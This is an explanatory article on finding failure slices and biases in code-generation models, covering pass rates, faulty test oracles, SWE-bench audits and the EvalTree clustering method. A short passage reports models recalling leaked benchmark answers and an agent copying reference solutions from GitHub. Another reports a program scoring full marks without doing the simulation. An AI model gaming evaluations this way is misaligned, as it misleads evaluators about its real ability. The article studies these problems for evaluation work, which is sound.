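# Automatically Finding Biases and Failure Slices in Code-Generation Models

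## What a failure slice is and why average scores hide it

Code generators are language models that write programs from a plain-language description, unfinished code or a conversation. The people who build or buy them mostly judge them by one number, the share of test problems they solve. That number can stay high while the model fails most of the time on one kind of request, such as requests about dates or databases. A group of requests like that is called a failure slice. A code generator can also write working programs that favor one library or cloud provider when nothing in the request calls for it. The branch of model evaluation that looks for both patterns took most of its methods from earlier work on image and text classifiers.

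### From a prompt to a pass rate

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems that later work still uses as a reference point. One problem, reprinted in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022), gives the model the first line of a function and a comment asking for the largest number smaller than n that divides n evenly, with the example that 15 gives 5. The model writes the rest. A script then runs the finished function on other inputs and checks that it returns 1 for 3 and 7 for 49. If every test passes, the program counts as correct.

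The tests serve as the oracle, the general term for whatever determines whether a program is correct. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with an oracle, and the pass rate is the share of tasks on which the model's program satisfies the oracle.

There is a complication, because code generators usually pick their words partly at random. The same prompt can produce a correct program now and a broken one a minute later. For three sample problems Chen and colleagues put the chance that a single attempt passes at 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. They therefore drew n programs per problem (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts would succeed:

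$$\text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{problems}}{\text{average}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible draws of k programs that contain only failures. With k = 1, the bracket reduces to c/n, the plain success rate. If 3 of 10 programs for a task are correct, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is about 0.92. A large k raises the score of a model that succeeds only occasionally. The main model in the 2021 paper solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Pass@1 is normally the better choice for finding weaknesses, since a user who asks for a program usually gets only one.

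Coding agents call the model in a loop. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical session. The agent receives a failing test, runs it to confirm the failure, reads the relevant source files, edits one of them and runs the test again. After every step, the software around the model, called the harness, adds the result to the history and sends the whole history back to the model. The harness also supplies the standing instructions (the system prompt) and the tools, and it controls what the model sees. The full record of the session is called a trajectory.

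An agent can fail for reasons that have little to do with the model inside it. Ben Sghaier and colleagues kept one model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness on the same 50 bug-fixing tasks. The share of bugs fixed did not improve significantly, although later releases used nearly twice as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). With only 50 tasks, the study could easily have missed a change of a few points. Still, a claim about an agent's weak spot has to name the harness version as well as the target model (the model being tested for weaknesses).

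### An invented example: forty tasks about time zones

In a hypothetical example, a team runs a code generator on 1,000 tasks and 85% pass. Forty of the tasks involve time zones.

| Tasks | Number | Pass | Fail | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time zones | 40 | 12 | 28 | 30% |
| Everything else | 960 | 838 | 122 | 87.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 850 | 150 | 85% |

The model fails time-zone tasks more than twice as often as it solves them, yet its overall pass rate is only 2.3 points below its pass rate on everything else. A weak group lowers the average by its share of the tasks times the gap in pass rates, here 0.04 × 57 points. The average would have been 83.8% if the model had failed all forty time-zone tasks and 87.8% if it had solved them all. That four-point range is about as wide as the sampling margin for an 85% score on 1,000 tasks, which is roughly two points either way. A manager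 who watches only the average could not tell this model from one whose 150 failures are spread evenly.

The group is much easier to see when the team looks only at the failures. Time zone tasks make up 4% of all tasks but 19% of the failures. If failures were spread evenly, the team would expect about six among the forty time zone tasks, but there are 28.

People make mistakes with dates and times too. *It's About Time* (2025) collected 151 such bugs from open-source Python projects. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models' answers about civil time rather than their code, lists some of the difficult cases: hours that do not exist because the clocks went forward, hours that happen twice, and offsets of thirty or forty-five minutes.

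Real benchmarks show the same masking, though less neatly. *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial models on 185 Python tasks in ten categories. Overall pass rates ranged from 77.3% to 98.9%, a spread of about 22 points. The best and worst models were 9.5 points apart in data processing and statistics, but 40 points apart in testing and code quality. That last category has only 15 tasks, so the 40-point gap is a difference of six tasks, and the study did not control for how hard the categories were. The results are decent evidence that an average hides where models differ, but weak evidence about any particular category.

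In the same results, the two best models each failed 2 of 185 tasks, which is too few to reveal a pattern. As models improve, a fixed benchmark produces fewer failures to search for patterns, so finding failure slices requires harder or more specialised inputs.

### Case, slice, mode and bias

Four words cause most of the confusion in this field, and the invented example can supply an instance of each.

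A failure case is one input on which the oracle rejects the model's output. For example, the team asks for a function that schedules a reminder for the same local time tomorrow. The model adds 24 hours, and on the night the clocks change the reminder goes off an hour late. Because the model samples at random, the failure may not recur on a second attempt.

A slice is a group of inputs with a common property that someone can state without looking at what the model wrote. One example is tasks whose description requires converting between time zones. A group defined by the model's error, such as tasks where the generated program doesn't account for daylight saving, is not a slice, because its pass rate is zero by construction and its definition can't be used to predict which new requests will fail. A failure slice is a slice on which the target model fails clearly more often than on comparable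 inputs.

The word "comparable" matters in that sentence because the forty time-zone tasks may just be long and fiddly, and the model may do equally badly on anything long and fiddly. Jha and Jha (2026) show how much difficulty can affect scores in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*. They used 315 contest problems, with equal numbers from seven algorithm types and three difficulty levels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 63.5% of them when the prompt asked for a written plan first. Its pass rate fell from 91.4% on the easiest level to 70.5% on the middle level and 28.6% on the hardest. It varied much less by algorithm type, from 60.0% to 68.9%, which is 27 to 31 problems out of 45 and could well be noise. If the hard problems had all been graph problems, the model would have appeared to have a graph weakness.

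A failure mode is defined by a recurring error, such as adding 24 hours where the task calls for one calendar day. That error can also occur outside the time-zone slice, for example in a billing task, and the slice can contain other failure modes. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, sorted 86,726 programs that had failed to compile or had crashed, mostly from smaller or older models, and found undeclared variables, missing imports and mismatched types among the common causes. Engineers can use such a list to decide what to repair, but users can't tell from it alone which requests are likely to fail.

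One kind of failure can become more common while the overall pass rate stays nearly the same, so the pass rate alone doesn't reveal the change. When Jha and Jha switched from asking for bare code to asking for a plan first, Claude's overall pass rate hardly changed (62.2% to 63.5%), but the number of its programs that would not compile rose from 9 to 31. They attribute the increase to formatting errors in long answers, though their limit of 2,048 tokens per answer may also have cut some programs short.

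A bias is a systematic tilt in what the model writes that the request does not justify, and the program may still work perfectly. For example, the time-zone code might always assume New York when the user names no city. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) documents biases toward particular companies' services. For one task about passing messages between programs, every model tested wrote code for Google's cloud service, except Amazon's models, which wrote code for Amazon's. Across 20 such scenarios, six of ten models linked to a provider chose that provider's services significantly more often than three models without such a link, by up to 18.8 percentage points. Code for either company's service would normally pass a unit test, which runs a piece of the program and compares the result with the expected one. Biases therefore need a different kind of measurement,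 usually a comparison of how often a choice appears under conditions that should not affect it.

### Why code is convenient and awkward at once

Errors in generated code are easier to identify than errors in open-ended writing, where two readers may disagree about whether an answer is wrong, because a computer can run the program. If a function should return 7 for 49 but returns 8, it is wrong, and a script can check this thousands of times an hour. Jones and Steinhardt chose code generation as their case study partly for this reason. The results are only as reliable as the tests, which have errors of their own. An audit of the *CodeAssay* tasks changed 9% of the correctness labels.

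After a program has been judged wrong, classifying the error is hard. A classifier that looks for cars in photographs can only miss a car or report one that isn't there, but a code generator can write any program, so the same mistake can take many forms. The 24-hour mistake might appear as an addition of 86,400 seconds in one answer and as a call to a date library in the next, with different variable names and in a different programming language. Jones and Steinhardt note that code that deletes all of a user's files can take so many forms that it is difficult to count how often a model produces it.

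An oracle can be used to identify 150 failed programs, but not to tell that 28 of them have something in common. Comparing the programs' text does not solve this problem. Chen and colleagues scored programs by their word overlap with a reference solution and found that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones. A wrong program may differ from the reference by a single character, while a correct one may share almost no text with it. A method that groups failures by how the code looks is therefore liable to put different errors together and separate identical ones.

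### Where slice discovery came from

The idea of a failure slice is older than code generators. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) searched tables of data for combinations of column values, such as country and sex, on which a model did badly. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with a score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The model scored 0.94 on patients already treated with a chest drain but 0.77 on untreated patients, the ones in danger. The average hid this gap because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains. X-ray images have no columns to search, and a radiologist found the pattern by reading through errors. *The Spotlight* (2021) and *Domino*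 (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) automated the search with software that turns each input into a list of numbers reflecting its content, then looks for regions where errors cluster. *Domino* found 36% of the weak groups that its makers had planted or already knew about. Most of this work concerned images, with a few simple text tasks such as judging sentiment. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) applied the approach to general language models, and compared two models with each other because "incorrect" is hard to define for free text.

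### The order of work

The first step is to run the target model on many inputs and have an oracle label each output as right or wrong. For a bias, the label records a choice, such as which provider's service the code calls. Labeling errors affect every later step. If the reference answers for the time-zone tasks ignore daylight saving, the team will discover a weakness in its own tests.

Next, a method or a person proposes candidate slices, which are guesses not yet checked on new data. Software can propose hundreds in an afternoon, and Chung and colleagues warned in 2018 that some slices will look bad by chance when a search covers enough of them. This happens most often with small slices.

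Checking a suspected slice therefore requires a held-out set of inputs that played no part in the search. In the invented example, the team would write down its definition of a time-zone task, collect or write new tasks that fit it, add tasks of similar length and difficulty that don't, and run the model on both. If the model passes 80% of the new time-zone tasks, the result on the original forty probably came from bad luck or from a narrower trait those tasks shared that the definition missed.

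A report of a failure slice should give the slice's definition, the counts behind both pass rates, and the versions of the model and the harness. It should not imply that the model has no other weak spots, because this kind of search can show that a systematic error exists but cannot prove that none does. *The Spotlight* points out this limit in its own method.

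## Deciding whether a generated program is wrong

Suppose the team in the time-zone example rereads its 28 failed programs and finds that 20 were right and failed only because the reference answers ignored daylight saving. Correcting these test errors raises the pass rate for time zones from 30% to 80% (32 out of 40), compared with 87.3% for everything else.

An oracle can reject a right program, which is a false failure, or accept a wrong one, which is a false pass. If a group of tasks has a true pass rate p, and the oracle rejects a share r of the right programs and accepts a share a of the wrong ones, the team will observe

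$$\text{observed pass rate} = p(1-r) + (1-p)a$$

When r and a are equal for two groups, the observed gap between the groups is the true gap multiplied by (1 − r − a). Label errors that fall evenly on all tasks therefore make real slices harder to spot but don't create false ones. Errors create a false slice only when they fall mostly on one group, which happens easily because one missing library or one over-strict test author affects many related tasks.

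### Four kinds of oracle

Fixed unit tests check only the inputs that someone chose in advance, so they miss errors that appear only on other inputs. For example, suppose a function should set a reminder for the same time the next day. If all its tests use dates in June, a program that adds 24 hours will probably pass, even though it gives the wrong time when the clocks change. Unit tests can also reject correct programs when the expected result includes a detail that the task description left open, such as the wording of an error message.

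Comparing a generated program with a reference program removes the need to write expected results. A script generates inputs, runs both programs on each one and looks for differences, so it can try thousands of cases. But if the reference has a bug, the comparison wrongly fails every program that avoids it. The method also rejects valid outputs that differ from the reference's when a task has several right answers or the script generates an input the task doesn't cover. The Turbulence benchmark uses a related method, in which one parameterized oracle checks answers to a whole family of similar questions.

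A static analyser examines code without running it, so it works even on code that the team can't run. It can catch some of the undeclared variables and mismatched types that Nogueira and colleagues found, but it can't determine whether the user wanted to add 24 hours. It also raises warnings about harmless code, such as a timestamp without a time zone in a program that uses one zone throughout. Its output is better for labelling a narrow property than for judging whether the whole program is wrong.

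Judge models, which are language models that grade another model's output, can handle requests that have no tests, but their verdicts are less stable than a script's. *Veritas* (2026) audited the judge for MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of how agents use tools. On 72 of 500 tasks, the judge changed its verdict when given identical input again, and on 47 it rejected a paraphrase of a correct answer. Some systems, such as ProbeLLM, therefore use tools to verify answers. Grading programs can also be wrong. *Veritas* found that the graders for 27 of 82 tasks in the benchmark Agents' Last Exam accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one.

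### Wrong programs that pass

HumanEval has fewer than ten tests per problem on average. To find out how much that matters, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) built EvalPlus, which they describe in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*. For each problem, they gave ChatGPT the reference solution and had it generate about 30 difficult inputs. A script then made small changes to these inputs, such as adding one to a number or dropping an item from a list, to produce about a thousand more. EvalPlus ran each generated program and the reference solution on all the inputs and compared the results. For 83 of the 164 problems, the researchers also wrote conditions that an input had to meet, so that no program failed on an input it was never meant to handle.

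GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on the old tests to 76.2% on EvalPlus's new ones. Two open models scored no better than ChatGPT on the old tests but overtook it on the new ones. One incorrect program that EvalPlus caught was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It sorted them correctly, but its last line converted the list to a set, which does not keep the order.

Those models are long out of date, but later benchmarks have the same problem. SWE-bench gives a coding agent a real bug report from an open-source Python project, along with the project's code, and asks for a patch (a change to the code). The patch counts as correct if it passes hidden tests from the developers' own fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had screened for faults. Wang, Pradel and Liu noticed in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench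 Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) that the grader ran only the test files that the developers had edited for that fix. When they ran all of each project's tests on patches from three agents, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the grader failed.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used GPT-5 to write new tests. They also had the model write incorrect patches that passed the existing tests, then generated tests to catch those patches. The new tests rejected about one in five (2,184 of 11,041) of the previously passing patches from 30 leading systems. The top-ranked system's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. In one task, 25 patches stored a database password without first converting it to text. The original test missed this error because it used only passwords that were already text.

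The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches by hand. They attributed 47 to wrong logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but not the edge cases. Weak tests pass these incomplete fixes, which makes failure slices harder to find because many narrow weaknesses would appear in edge cases.

Stronger tests can introduce errors. Yu and colleagues found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests that were too closely tied to the reference patch, and they corrected these tests by hand. Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a tool that looks for tests that give different results for an agent's patch and the developers' fix. It found such tests for 29.6% of passing patches. They inspected 77 of these patches and judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, but could not decide about the other 51. A difference from the reference is a good reason to inspect a program, but it often isn't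 enough to call the program wrong.

### Right programs that fail

The best-known audit of false failures comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

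In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. One pylint task, for example, is to show type hints in a diagram. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the description, so a patch that solves the problem under any other function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that was not in the description. One sympy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% of tasks had other faults.

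OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4% found to be faulty is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362. The selected group is still more relevant to slice discovery, because a search for weaknesses starts from tasks that a model keeps failing.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, measured how large a false weak area can become. They gave two judge models each task's description and tests and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models answered no for 117 of the 500 tasks. The 30 leading submissions solved an average of 31% of those tasks and 88% of the others, a gap about as large as in the invented time-zone example. In one of the 117, a date widget crashes when given an enormous year. The task description calls only for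 stopping the crash, but the test requires the exact string "0-0-0". A tool that grouped failures by topic could easily count this one as evidence of weakness in handling dates.

Flagged tasks might be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the unstated requirements in the tests and then regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed. That figure is an upper bound on the share of false failures, because looser tests also let some wrong patches through. When they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed. Together, the results suggest that much, but not all, of the gap came from the tests.

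Reference programs can also produce false failures. Liu and colleagues found mistakes in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One of these solutions, which checks whether a date is valid, rejects every date that falls on the 31st, such as 31 December 1999, because it is missing a pair of brackets. If Liu and colleagues had not repaired it, EvalPlus would have marked correct date-handling programs as wrong.

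### Faulty environments and leaked answers

After the 2026 audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. It withdrew the recommendation five months later, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. The main defect was unstated requirements in 141 tasks, and a problem with the grading setup or the container (the packaged environment in which the tests run) in 247.

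Many of these defects correlated with a property that a slice search might well use. For Go projects, the grader ran the entire test suite, which caused timeouts and exhausted the memory. The researchers restricted it to the relevant tests on 253 tasks, and those failures went away. A team that had grouped the old results by language could have reported a weakness in Go. Another test needed SoftHSM, which simulates a device that stores cryptographic keys. The container didn't include it, so the test never ran and the grader counted a failure, which looks like a weakness in security code. Results can also depend on whose machines run the tests. Epoch AI uses only the 484 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

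Leaked answers distort the labels in the opposite direction. Every frontier model OpenAI tested in its February audit could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered nearly impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning shows it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. Agents with internet access can look answers up instead. Dan and colleagues describe a model that copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. After they blocked the site, it still solved only 237 of those tasks. If leaked answers help a model on famous projects, tasks from obscure projects will look like a failure slice even when they are no harder.

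### Tests written by models

Few teams have enough hand-written tests, so many ask a language model to write more. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how seeing a faulty program affects the tests a model writes. They gave 11 models 470 programming tasks in five versions: the description alone, the description with a correct program, the description with an incorrect program, the correct program alone, and the incorrect program alone. A test counted as accurate if a known correct program passed it.

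When models were given only the description, about 72% of the tests were accurate, averaged over the three benchmarks. Adding a correct program raised this only slightly, to 73.9%, but adding an incorrect one lowered it to 47.1%. The models are old (GPT-4 and Claude 3 were among the best), so the percentages themselves are of limited use today.

The effect has persisted in newer models. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) tested 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 318 Java methods with real bugs and their repaired versions. Zhao and colleagues counted a test as a sign that the bug had misled the model only if it passed on the buggy version and failed on the repaired one. They object to a 2024 measure that counted every test the buggy program passes, because a bug usually affects only a few inputs and most such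 tests also pass on the repaired program. Even by the stricter count, buggy code in the prompt led to significantly more misleading tests, and to fewer tests that exposed the bug. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites another experiment in which fault detection fell from 25% to about 14% when the tests were generated from faulty code.

Zhao and colleagues address this by having a model describe what the code is meant to do and then write the tests from that description alone. They found that the description helped little if the model could still see the code when writing the tests. A team looking for failure slices is in a better position because it already has the original request. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) uses a version of this method in which the model keeps a test's inputs and writes the expected result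 from the task description.

A target model that writes both the program and its tests may still misread the request the same way in both. For example, it may interpret "the same time tomorrow" as 24 hours later. Wrong programs will then pass the tests in the areas where the model is weak. Huang and colleagues found that models were less easily misled by their own faulty code than by other faulty code, but that result does not cover misread requests. It is safer to have a different model write the tests, and to plant a few known bugs and check that the tests catch them. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, also recommends trying generated tests on known faults. Code coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests execute, is a poor substitute for this check. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*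 (2026) reports only a weak link between coverage and bug finding when the model wrote its tests from buggy code.

### Why one attempt per task is not enough

Even a perfect oracle gives unstable labels if the team samples each task only once. Imagine 1,000 tasks on which the target model has the same 85% chance of success, so that no failure slice exists. Two runs would each produce about 150 failures, but only 22 or 23 tasks would fail both times. Any pattern that software found by grouping the failures from one run would be due to chance.

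The solution is to sample each task several times and record the share of attempts that pass, which also distinguishes two situations that look identical after one run. In the time-zone example, 12 of 40 programs passed. The model may solve 12 of those tasks every time and never solve the other 28, or it may have a 30% chance of solving each of the 40. The team should look for what distinguishes the 28 failed tasks only in the first case, because in the second, chance determined which tasks failed. Ten attempts per task would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart, although the pass rate for any single task would remain imprecise. For example, 3 passes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 11% and 60%. More attempts per task also don't replace more tasks when testing whether a whole slice is weak.

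The oracle can vary too. A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on another with the same program, perhaps because it depends on timing or on the order in which tests run. Wang and colleagues ran each of their generated tests 20 times on both patches, and kept a test only if it passed every time on one patch and failed at least once on the other. A team should therefore rerun the same program to measure noise in the oracle, and generate new programs to measure variation in the model, so that it doesn't mistake an unreliable test for an unreliable model.

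### Auditing a sample of failures by hand

Before any software groups the failures, people should read some of them. The following procedure combines steps from the audits above.

1. **Check the oracle on known cases.** Run the reference program and an empty answer on every task, in the same environment as the target model. The reference should always pass and the empty answer should always fail, as Dan and colleagues confirmed for all 642 tasks in their release. Repair or drop any task that doesn't behave this way.

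2. **Set aside failures that aren't verdicts.** Record whether each failure was a wrong result, a timeout, a memory error, a missing package or a test that never ran. Only the first kind is direct evidence of a wrong program. A timeout may mean slow code or a busy machine, so rerun those programs with a longer limit.

3. **Draw a random sample of failures, and some passes.** Fifty failures are enough for a first look. If ten turn out to be false, the share among all failures is probably between 11% and 33%. In the time-zone example about nine of the fifty would be time-zone tasks, so a group that already looks suspicious needs a few more. The passes matter because failures can't reveal a weak test. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a fluid-dynamics task on which a 134-line program got full marks without simulating anything, because it evaluated formulas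 printed in the task description.

4. **Have two people judge each case separately.** They should read the request first and write down what a right program must do, and only then look at the tests and the generated program. If a judge model has already commented on the case, they should read its comment last. OpenAI's reviewers of SWE-Bench Pro likewise reached their own judgment before they saw the automated analysis. Dan and colleagues' engineers rejected automated complaints about 45 of 200 tasks, so a model's complaint shouldn't settle the matter.

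5. **Demand something that runs.** *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), which audited 2,265 training tasks, has a useful rule for this. To call a test too strict, the auditor must produce a reasonable alternative solution that the test rejects. To call it too weak, the auditor must produce an input that exposes a program the test accepted. Whether the alternative is reasonable remains a matter of judgment.

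6. **Label the cause and allow "undecided".** Useful labels are model error, wrong test, vague request, environment fault and undecided. Wang and colleagues could not settle two thirds of their cases, and forcing those into right or wrong would have made the labels look more certain than they were.

7. **Correct the cause everywhere.** If one failure came from a missing package, find every task that needs the package, repair them all and run them again. When a repair adds a requirement to a vague request, ask someone who has not seen the reference to solve the task from the new text alone, as Dan and colleagues did. Then compare the share of false failures across the main groups of tasks. If that share is much higher in one group, leave the group out of the search until its tests are fixed.

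## Grouping existing test results into weak areas

Once a team has audited its oracle, it has a table with one row per task, showing the request, a reference solution and whether the target model's program passed. Sorting the rows into groups is the easiest way to look for weak areas, because nobody has to write new tasks or run the target model again. Some benchmarks come with topic labels that can be used to group the rows in a spreadsheet, but the labels are often too coarse. A model may do well overall on tasks for the data library Pandas and still fail most of those that involve reshaping a table.

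### How EvalTree builds its groups

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) forms the groups automatically. It arranges a benchmark's tasks in a tree whose branches stand for increasingly narrow skills. The method has four steps.

1. A language model reads each task with its reference solution and writes a phrase naming the skill the task requires, such as "converting timestamps between time zones". The prompt tells it to leave out details of the particular task.
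2. An embedding model turns each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. A standard procedure called K-means divides the lists into k clusters. It places k center points, assigns each list to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its cluster, and repeats this until the clusters settle. EvalTree tries every k from 2 to 10, keeps the best division, and then divides each cluster again in the same way.
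4. A language model describes each cluster by summarizing the descriptions of the smaller clusters inside it, working from the bottom of the tree to the top.

The silhouette score decides which k is best. For one task, let a be its average distance to the other tasks in its cluster, and b its average distance to the tasks in the nearest other cluster. The task's score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

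A task with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6, so it sits well inside its own cluster. A negative score means the task is closer to the neighboring cluster than to its own. EvalTree averages the scores of all tasks for each k and picks the k with the highest average. If no division has a positive average, it stops dividing that branch.

None of these steps uses the pass or fail marks, so every cluster is a slice in the strict sense, and the same tree can be used for any number of target models. But the tree can separate tasks only by differences that the skill phrases mention. If a model fails whenever an input table is empty, and no phrase mentions empty tables, those failures will be scattered across the tree.

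### Deciding which groups are weak

The user sets a pass rate τ (the Greek letter tau) below which a group counts as weak. EvalTree then runs a binomial test on each node, which is its name for a group in the tree. If the model solved s of the n tasks in a node, the test computes how likely a model with a true pass rate of τ would be to solve that few or fewer:

$$P(X \le s) = \sum_{i=0}^{s} \binom{n}{i}\,\tau^{i}(1-\tau)^{n-i}$$

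With τ at 60%, solving 16 of 40 tasks gives a probability of about 0.01. Solving 4 of 10 is the same pass rate but gives 0.17, which could easily be bad luck. EvalTree's default cutoff is 0.05, so only the node with 40 tasks counts as weak. The next table shows how badly a model must do before a node of a given size counts as weak at τ = 60%.

| Tasks in the node | Most the model can solve | Pass rate |
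|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 20 | 7 | 35% |
| 40 | 18 | 45% |

EvalTree's second rule is to report a weak node only if every direct child with at least 20 tasks is also weak. This keeps it from reporting a broad area when the model is weak in only one part of it. Suppose a node called "handling dates" has 60 tasks and the model solved 27, which is significantly below 60%. One child holds 40 time-zone tasks with 16 solved, and the other holds 20 formatting tasks with 11 solved. The formatting result isn't significantly below 60% (p ≈ 0.40), so EvalTree moves down the tree and reports only the time-zone node. With just one fewer formatting task, that child would have been too small to count, and EvalTree would have reported all of "handling dates".

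Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't correct these tests for multiple comparisons, so a tree with many nodes can produce false positives. They leave it to users to account for this when choosing τ.

A node can also fall below the fixed threshold just because its tasks are hard. In the Codeforces study by Jha and Jha, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 28.6% of the hardest problems, so almost any large group of such problems would count as weak at τ = 60%, whatever its topic. Faulty grading has the same effect. Zeng and colleagues found that an apparent weakness of GPT-4 reflected how people voted on the ranking site Chatbot Arena. EvalTree's output is therefore best treated as a list of candidate slices to compare with tasks of similar difficulty.

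### EvalTree against TextDiff and QualEval

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two older methods that also list weaknesses in plain language. TextDiff, from 2022, was designed to describe how two collections of text differ. In Zeng and colleagues' version, GPT-4o reads 50 tasks that the target model failed and 50 that it solved, then proposes 20 weaknesses. A smaller model checks every task against every proposal, and the method keeps the proposals whose matching tasks have the lowest pass rates.

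QualEval, from 2024, uses pass/fail results only in its last step. A language model reads the benchmark in batches of 20 tasks, lists the skills involved, and merges the lists into 20 skills. It then rates each skill's relevance to each task from 1 to 5. An optimization program assigns each task to two skills, and the skills with the lowest pass rates count as weaknesses. QualEval's code was not public, so Zeng and colleagues wrote their own version, and the comparison depends partly on the quality of that version.

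The first of their three assessments checked the reported weaknesses on held-out tasks from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and from a collection of ordinary chatbot requests. The target models did worst in the areas that EvalTree reported. TextDiff listed matrices and determinants as a weakness of one target model (Llama 3.1 8B), but the model solved 60% of the held-out MATH problems involving them, compared with 48.7% overall.

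For the second assessment, Zeng and colleagues simulated a model with planted weaknesses. They wrote ten weaknesses for each benchmark and randomly generated a pass or fail for each task. A task involving none of the weaknesses had a 70% chance of a pass, and each weakness involved multiplied that chance by 0.2 (0.4 or 0.5 in other runs). They then compared the tasks covered by the reported weaknesses with those covered by the planted ones. Precision measures how much of what a method reported was really weak, recall measures how much of the planted weakness it covered, and F1 combines the two. The table gives one result on MATH with ten reported weaknesses, and the approximate cost of finding 20.

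| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost (EvalTree = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 20 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 8 |
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 1 |

TextDiff and QualEval cover nearly all of the planted weaknesses because they describe weaknesses broadly. For example, when the planted weakness was a particular theorem about the roots of polynomials, EvalTree named the theorem, while TextDiff named polynomials and their roots in general. EvalTree missed more of the planted weaknesses, so a team that most wants to avoid omissions might prefer a broader method. The simulation also assumes that weaknesses follow skills a person can name, which is the case EvalTree was built for.

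The third assessment used a code model, DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B, and DS-1000, a benchmark of 1,000 data-science problems in Python. Zeng and colleagues ran EvalTree on 600 of the problems with τ at 40% and found five weaknesses. GPT-4o mini wrote 128 new problems aimed at those weaknesses, along with solutions, and the researchers trained the code model on them. Its accuracy on the other 400 problems rose from 29.2% to 36.9%, averaged over five training runs. Training on the same amount of data aimed at TextDiff's or QualEval's weaknesses, or at data-science coding in general, helped less.

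These comparisons matter more than the 7.7-point gain, because a base model has not been trained to follow instructions and might improve after seeing 128 worked examples of almost anything. The result also depends on how the tree is built. Accuracy reached only 33.4% when the researchers replaced K-means with a clustering method that always splits a group in two. The target model is small and very old by current standards, so the experiment is better evidence that the groups carry useful information than that a modern code generator would gain as much.

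### Whether the weak areas stay weak

In *TIDE*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared EvalTree with their own method on more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and social bias, none of which tests code generation. For each benchmark, they built the groups from 1,500 tasks and held out another 1,500 for checking. On the held-out tasks, the model's score in EvalTree's weak areas was less than three points below its average in 11 of the 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks, including two where it was above average. EvalTree did much better on the reasoning benchmark BBH, where the gap was 12 to 22 points for four of the five models.

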